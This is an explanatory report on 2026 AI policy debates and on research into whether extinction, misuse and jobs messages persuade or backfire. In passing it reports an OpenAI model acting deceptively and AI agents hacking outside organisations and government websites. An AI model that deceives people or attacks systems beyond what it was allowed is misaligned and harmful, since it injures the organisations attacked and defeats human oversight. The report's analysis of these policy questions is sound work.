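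House leaders showed less urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November elections. Although alarm about extinction was at its height, Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres, which dealt with an everyday harm. He gave no sign of wanting broader rules for AI.

Asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, President Trump said, "No, I don't have any." He worried that America might lose its lead over China, which he put at about a year, as Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) reported. Four days later he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Reuters' *Trump says US has tools to keep AI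 safe* (2026).

### What followed by December

The bill Sanders and Casar presented on 23 September would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The sponsors appealed to more than one kind of risk. Sanders compared the danger to Chernobyl and a pandemic, and also warned about threats to democratic institutions and the financial system. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Common Dreams, 2026) highlighted the argument that a handful of technology executives should not write their own rules when humanity's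 future is at stake.

The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. The objection has some force, because an OpenAI model had acted deceptively that summer. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that one ally, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

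On 29 September, less than three weeks after denying any concern, Trump signed an accord with six leading technology companies, which promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. On 3 December Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. This is official action of a sort, but it falls well short of what the warnings seemed to call for.

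Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). He had complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Campaigners now have to explain that a ban on superintelligence would not ban all AI.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Several had said before the election that they would deal with AI in the new Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It says strong legislation has become much more likely, though a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

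### Was it the story, the speakers or the hacking?

Congress had heard the extinction story before September. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the one-sentence warning in 2023, and ControlAI had been briefing congressional offices for about a year. If the story alone had been enough to move Congress, the reaction should have come earlier.

Coxon and Hubinger added credibility because Coxon had given up money to speak and Hubinger was criticising the work of his own employer, Anthropic. Neither fits the suspicion that people warn about AI to advertise it, although Hubinger still had an interest in the company's success.

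Politicians had also just heard about AI systems behaving in ways that resembled the warnings. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that by early August AI agents had hacked outside organisations and the White House was already agreeing a voluntary system for reviewing leading models. The September accord therefore continued a policy that began before Coxon resigned. The superintelligence bills were also being prepared before his post, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) appeared the day before it.

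The rush of statements from Congress came after the insiders spoke, which suggests the insiders had an effect that the hacking alone did not. But the hacking probably made people readier to believe them, much as it did in Engagious's focus groups. The summer recess may also have delayed Congress's response to the incidents. And more reports of AI agents attacking government websites came out later in September and in October, so Coxon and Hubinger can't be credited with all the pressure after the first week. Most likely, the story worked because credible people told it soon after events that made it plausible, which is a situation a campaign can prepare for but can't easily create.

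### California's second attempt

California legislators tried the catastrophe argument two years earlier with SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and aimed to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down and hire auditors. When Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected to regulating models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which dropped the shutdown and audit requirements. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It still defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass death and huge financial damage, and still covers models that evade their developers'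 control. SB 53 passed with nearly the same story but much lighter obligations, which supports Soares's friend, who had thought a milder bill might pass. But Anthropic's endorsement of the bill and an expert report Newsom had already commissioned may also have made a difference.

### From catastrophe to opportunity at the summits

International summits moved the other way. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of potentially catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, which put more weight on inclusive and sustainable development than on catastrophe. Days before Coxon's resignation,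 the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated 2 September, still opened with the promise of productivity and industrial growth. These summits show that governments can endorse a warning and drop it within two years, especially after a change of leaders.

### China, misuse and Big Tech in Washington

Misuse has been the easiest danger for the Trump administration to act on. In June 2026 an executive order told the Treasury and two security agencies to work with industry on finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Such a measure suits an administration that wants to beat China, because it protects the country without slowing American companies. David Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser on AI, argued at the time that unnecessary regulation was the biggest threat to American innovation.

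The main challenge to that view on the right is populist. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, says AI is working against ordinary workers and installing a rich and powerful elite, which is close to the power concentration story. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) showed voters statements without naming the speakers and found that 44% agreed with Hawley's, while 35% agreed with one from Sacks about cutting red tape so that American companies could win. The survey's sponsor, the Institute for Family Studies, opposes efforts to stop states from regulating AI, but the populists have also won in Congress, where Republican leaders twice failed to attach a measure blocking state regulation to must-pass bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one version, after Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that it would let technology companies exploit children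 and artists. Concern about everyday harms and distrust of Big Tech therefore helped defeat a measure, which is easier than passing one. Trump later pursued the same goal through an executive order.

### What the companies and Beijing tell officials

The heads of AI companies have told officials different stories at different times. In July 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned a Senate subcommittee that AI could soon help many more people carry out biological attacks, which is misuse. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licensing powerful models when he testified in 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. In September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published a plan for slowing development, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it. Trump rejected the idea despite this shared warning from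 the people building the technology. Some politicians also suspect that companies ask for rules to protect themselves from competitors.

Chinese officials talk about control but avoid talk of doom. Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI would always remain under human control, and a foreign ministry spokesman answered Amodei's plan by criticising "fearmongering" and vicious competition, according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). Xi acknowledged the danger without accepting any particular limit on Chinese companies or saying which humans should be in control. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump turned down calls to work with China on safety after Xi's September visit. When the two met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

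## Do any of these stories backfire?

A message backfires when it leaves its sender's cause worse off than saying nothing would have, so finishing last in a message test doesn't show that it backfired. Critics say talk of extinction does backfire, by distracting from present harms, making people deny the danger or give up, and sounding like an advertisement for AI. Any of the stories could also persuade people and still lead to the wrong law.

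### Distraction from present harms

In 2023, an editorial in Nature urged readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already posing risks. *Big bang, low bar*, which argues against the editorial, quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes similar criticisms from two scholars. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, sees the extinction story as a diversion used by people who invest heavily in AI companies. David Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that companies use the story to look responsible and politicians use it to hide their failure to deal with present problems.

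Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such stories distract ordinary readers. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing similar across topics.

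In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked people what AI was capable of causing. They later realised that the answers might mix up how likely a harm was with how much it would matter, so they asked about these separately in the second experiment and used all three questions in the third. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines in scale points. "Significant" marks results that held up after correcting for testing many hypotheses.

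| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 (significant) | – | +0.25 (significant) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (significant) | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem somewhat more possible and, if anything, did the same for present harms. The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in June. Half of the May sample was British, but the June sample was entirely American, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

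Nobody has run a comparable test on legislators, funders or newsrooms, where time and money spent on one danger are not available for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes this gap in the experiments, and the evidence on institutions is thin. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, so at least those legislators had heard the story and resisted it. In Washington, the September warnings did not push a data centre bill off the House's agenda. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, however, found that only 3% of researchers worried most about existential risk, and called this a corrective to media hype. That may mean newsrooms give extinction more space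 than researchers would, but a survey of researchers can't measure coverage.

At least one prominent critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, has said he was wrong about distraction. He has also said that even in policy fights, campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work.

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023), who both helped organise the one-sentence extinction statement, argue that present and future harms have common causes. One of their examples is an American health system's algorithm that was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It measured need by past spending, so it discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had spent less. Brauner and Chan see the same problem in a future system that pursues the wrong goal with far more power. In both cases, they argue, developers don't know how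 to make AI reliably do what they intend, and competition pushes them to release it anyway. They concede that the two kinds of harm sometimes need different work, but think independent audits and public oversight of computing power would help with both.

### Denial and despair

Trippenbach and colleagues blame the weakness of extinction messages on people's avoidance of death, poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of personal connection to the danger. Their argument about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and that they cope by clinging to what they already believe. If so, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention, but most would dismiss it.

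Trippenbach and colleagues admit they have no direct experimental evidence that messages about AI trigger these mechanisms. Psychologists also dispute terror management theory itself. *Not so terrifying after all?* reports failed attempts to reproduce the effects of death reminders, although it also mentions nearly forty years of studies that support the theory.

One experiment gives some evidence that frightening people about AI doesn't make them deny the risk. Johanna, who posted the results of an Oxford master's dissertation online, assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised perceptions of risk the most. Of its readers, 9% rated the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to rate it extremely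 low. The frightening article also increased support for a pause in AI development the most, but readers found it less credible than the other articles. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, and the hopeful one did so at least as much as the frightening one, partly because its readers had more faith that regulation would work. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

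*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which has a co-author from MIRI, found a larger shift after a talk at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew the least about the subject changed their estimates the most. But people who choose to attend a talk on AI and extinction are unlikely to push such thoughts away.

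*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a small poll by the research group AI Impacts, reports the closest result to a measured backfire. People estimated the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment, read an argument for the danger and then estimated again. In the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments and asked 500 people, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. The argument that experts take the risk seriously did worst, though campaigners use it constantly. The first round was tiny, but it resembles real debates, where campaigners can seldom keep people from hearing their opponents' replies.

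People who reject the extinction story seldom give reasons that sound like fear of death. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, from 2023, sorted the explanations of 342 Americans who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence. Some gave more than one reason:

- 36% said other problems mattered more, often climate change.
- 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction.
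- 22% said AI was not a threat yet.
- 9% said humans would stay in control of it.
- 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

Younger people were much more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% against 28%). Many respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war, so the wording that made the sentence forceful may also have put some people off. One respondent couldn't believe AI was close to being dangerous when Siri still got text messages wrong. These answers predate the hacking incidents of 2026, which probably weakened the objection that AI isn't dangerous yet. Rethink Priorities also cautions that people may not know their real reasons, so the answers can't rule out that some were unconsciously avoiding thoughts of death.

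### Bringing the danger closer

Nearer dates didn't help in a test with job losses, as they should have if distance is the obstacle. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told American adults that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry, perhaps because people found it more believable. Support for measures such as retraining and a basic income hardly changed. The result is also weak evidence against the explanation from exponential growth, since people who hadn't worked out how soon the technology might arrive didn't become alarmed when told.

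Climate campaigners have tried to close the same gap for years, with inconsistent results. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on the climate in 2050 or AI-written letters from that year, some written as if by the parent's own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on whether parents donated a 50-cent bonus to a reforestation charity. They also made the good future seem less likely, which is a step towards despair. In a British survey of 418 people, those who felt fear about climate change supported climate policies more, while those who felt dread supported them less.

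Making a danger feel close can sometimes change opinions. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), working with an AI to write a personal story about a distant policy risk made the risk feel closer than an expert's account did, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Participants' policy views moved by about half a standard deviation on satellite cybersecurity but only 0.16 standard deviations on science funding, and neither topic involves AI escaping control.

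*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced both public opinion and policy, which seems to contradict the theory that people can't engage with extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. By that reasoning, an extinction warning can work once people can connect it to a real event, as Engagious's groups could after hearing about a hacking incident.

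A story about jobs can backfire for a campaign that needs signatures if it also mentions benefits. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either a fictional politician's statement about AI and automation or no statement. A pessimistic statement about jobs increased demand for government action by 6.7 percentage points but did not significantly change willingness to sign a petition. A balanced statement that also mentioned benefits increased demand for action by 4 points but reduced willingness to sign by 3.5 points. The effects on policy views had vanished a couple of months later.

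### The suspicion that it is all marketing

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, has written against "criti-hype", criticism that advertises a company's product by repeating the company's boasts as warnings. Vice applied the idea to AI doom on its podcast. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists ways critics think the extinction story helps companies. In the critics' view, the story makes products sound powerful, attracts investment, and lets executives present themselves as the only people who can help frightened regulators. It also lets them call for rules on hypothetical future systems while avoiding rules on the ones they already sell.

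Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, make nearly the opposite complaint, that companies use fear to get more regulation rather than to escape it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, and Sacks blamed Anthropic for state rules that he said were hurting startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

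Brauner and Chan answer the claim that the extinction statement was an industry ploy by noting that most signatories were academics with no job in the industry. But the executives' signatures brought the statement much of its publicity. Not every company acts as though talk of doom is good for business. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose "more hysterical". Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that talk of danger helps companies raise money but frightens their customers, and cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively.

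Many people share the suspicion of executives. Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) found that 56% of 216 computer science professors at leading American universities thought AI company heads were disingenuous in calling for regulation. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults. Elon Musk's warnings of existential risk resonated with many of them, but a majority did not trust him to manage that risk, and several pointed out unprompted that he was building the technology he warned about. People can evidently believe a warning and distrust the person giving it. Neither survey measured whether distrust made people less willing to support regulation, so neither shows that the warnings backfired.

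### Winning the wrong remedy

Misuse is the story most likely to encourage secrecy, because a government that fears AI-designed viruses has good reason to limit who can use or inspect the strongest models. Those limits would leave the models in fewer hands, which is what people worried about power concentration want to avoid. This is still only an argument, because none of the message tests measured whether people who hear about bioweapons become more supportive of secrecy.

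There is slightly more evidence on the race with China. In Engagious's groups, conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting chips and using them against the United States, and some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to carry on. Yet most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Extinction stories could also feed a race, since a country may want to be the first to acquire a technology powerful enough to end humanity. Trump responded to the September warnings by talking about America's lead over China, but beating China was already his administration's policy.

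Stories about power may split opinion by party, especially if they name a villain. Slingshot Strategies found that people's opinions of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, depended less on the product than on how they already felt about him. But Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons won praise across party lines. Campaigners might therefore avoid a split by attacking a specific abuse of power instead of a famous person, though nobody has tested the two approaches against each other.

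Seismic's own researchers acknowledge the main danger of leading with everyday harms, which is that such campaigns could stall at age limits for chatbots, parental controls or content warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues write that this would calm the public without giving government any new ability to deal with catastrophe. They hope that anger over chatbot-related suicides will instead lead to safety testing before release, outside audits and legal liability, all of which could also apply to more dangerous systems. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, since separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda, but they call this a guide to thinking and not a prediction.

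The jobs experiment gives that hope only weak support. Battiston and colleagues found that people became slightly more supportive of redistribution, education and regulation after reading any of the three statements. The regulation options were stronger rules for AI and social media and the break-up of big technology companies, so talk about jobs may build some support for rules that reach beyond employment. But the survey included no policy aimed at catastrophe, and the gains had disappeared by the follow-up.
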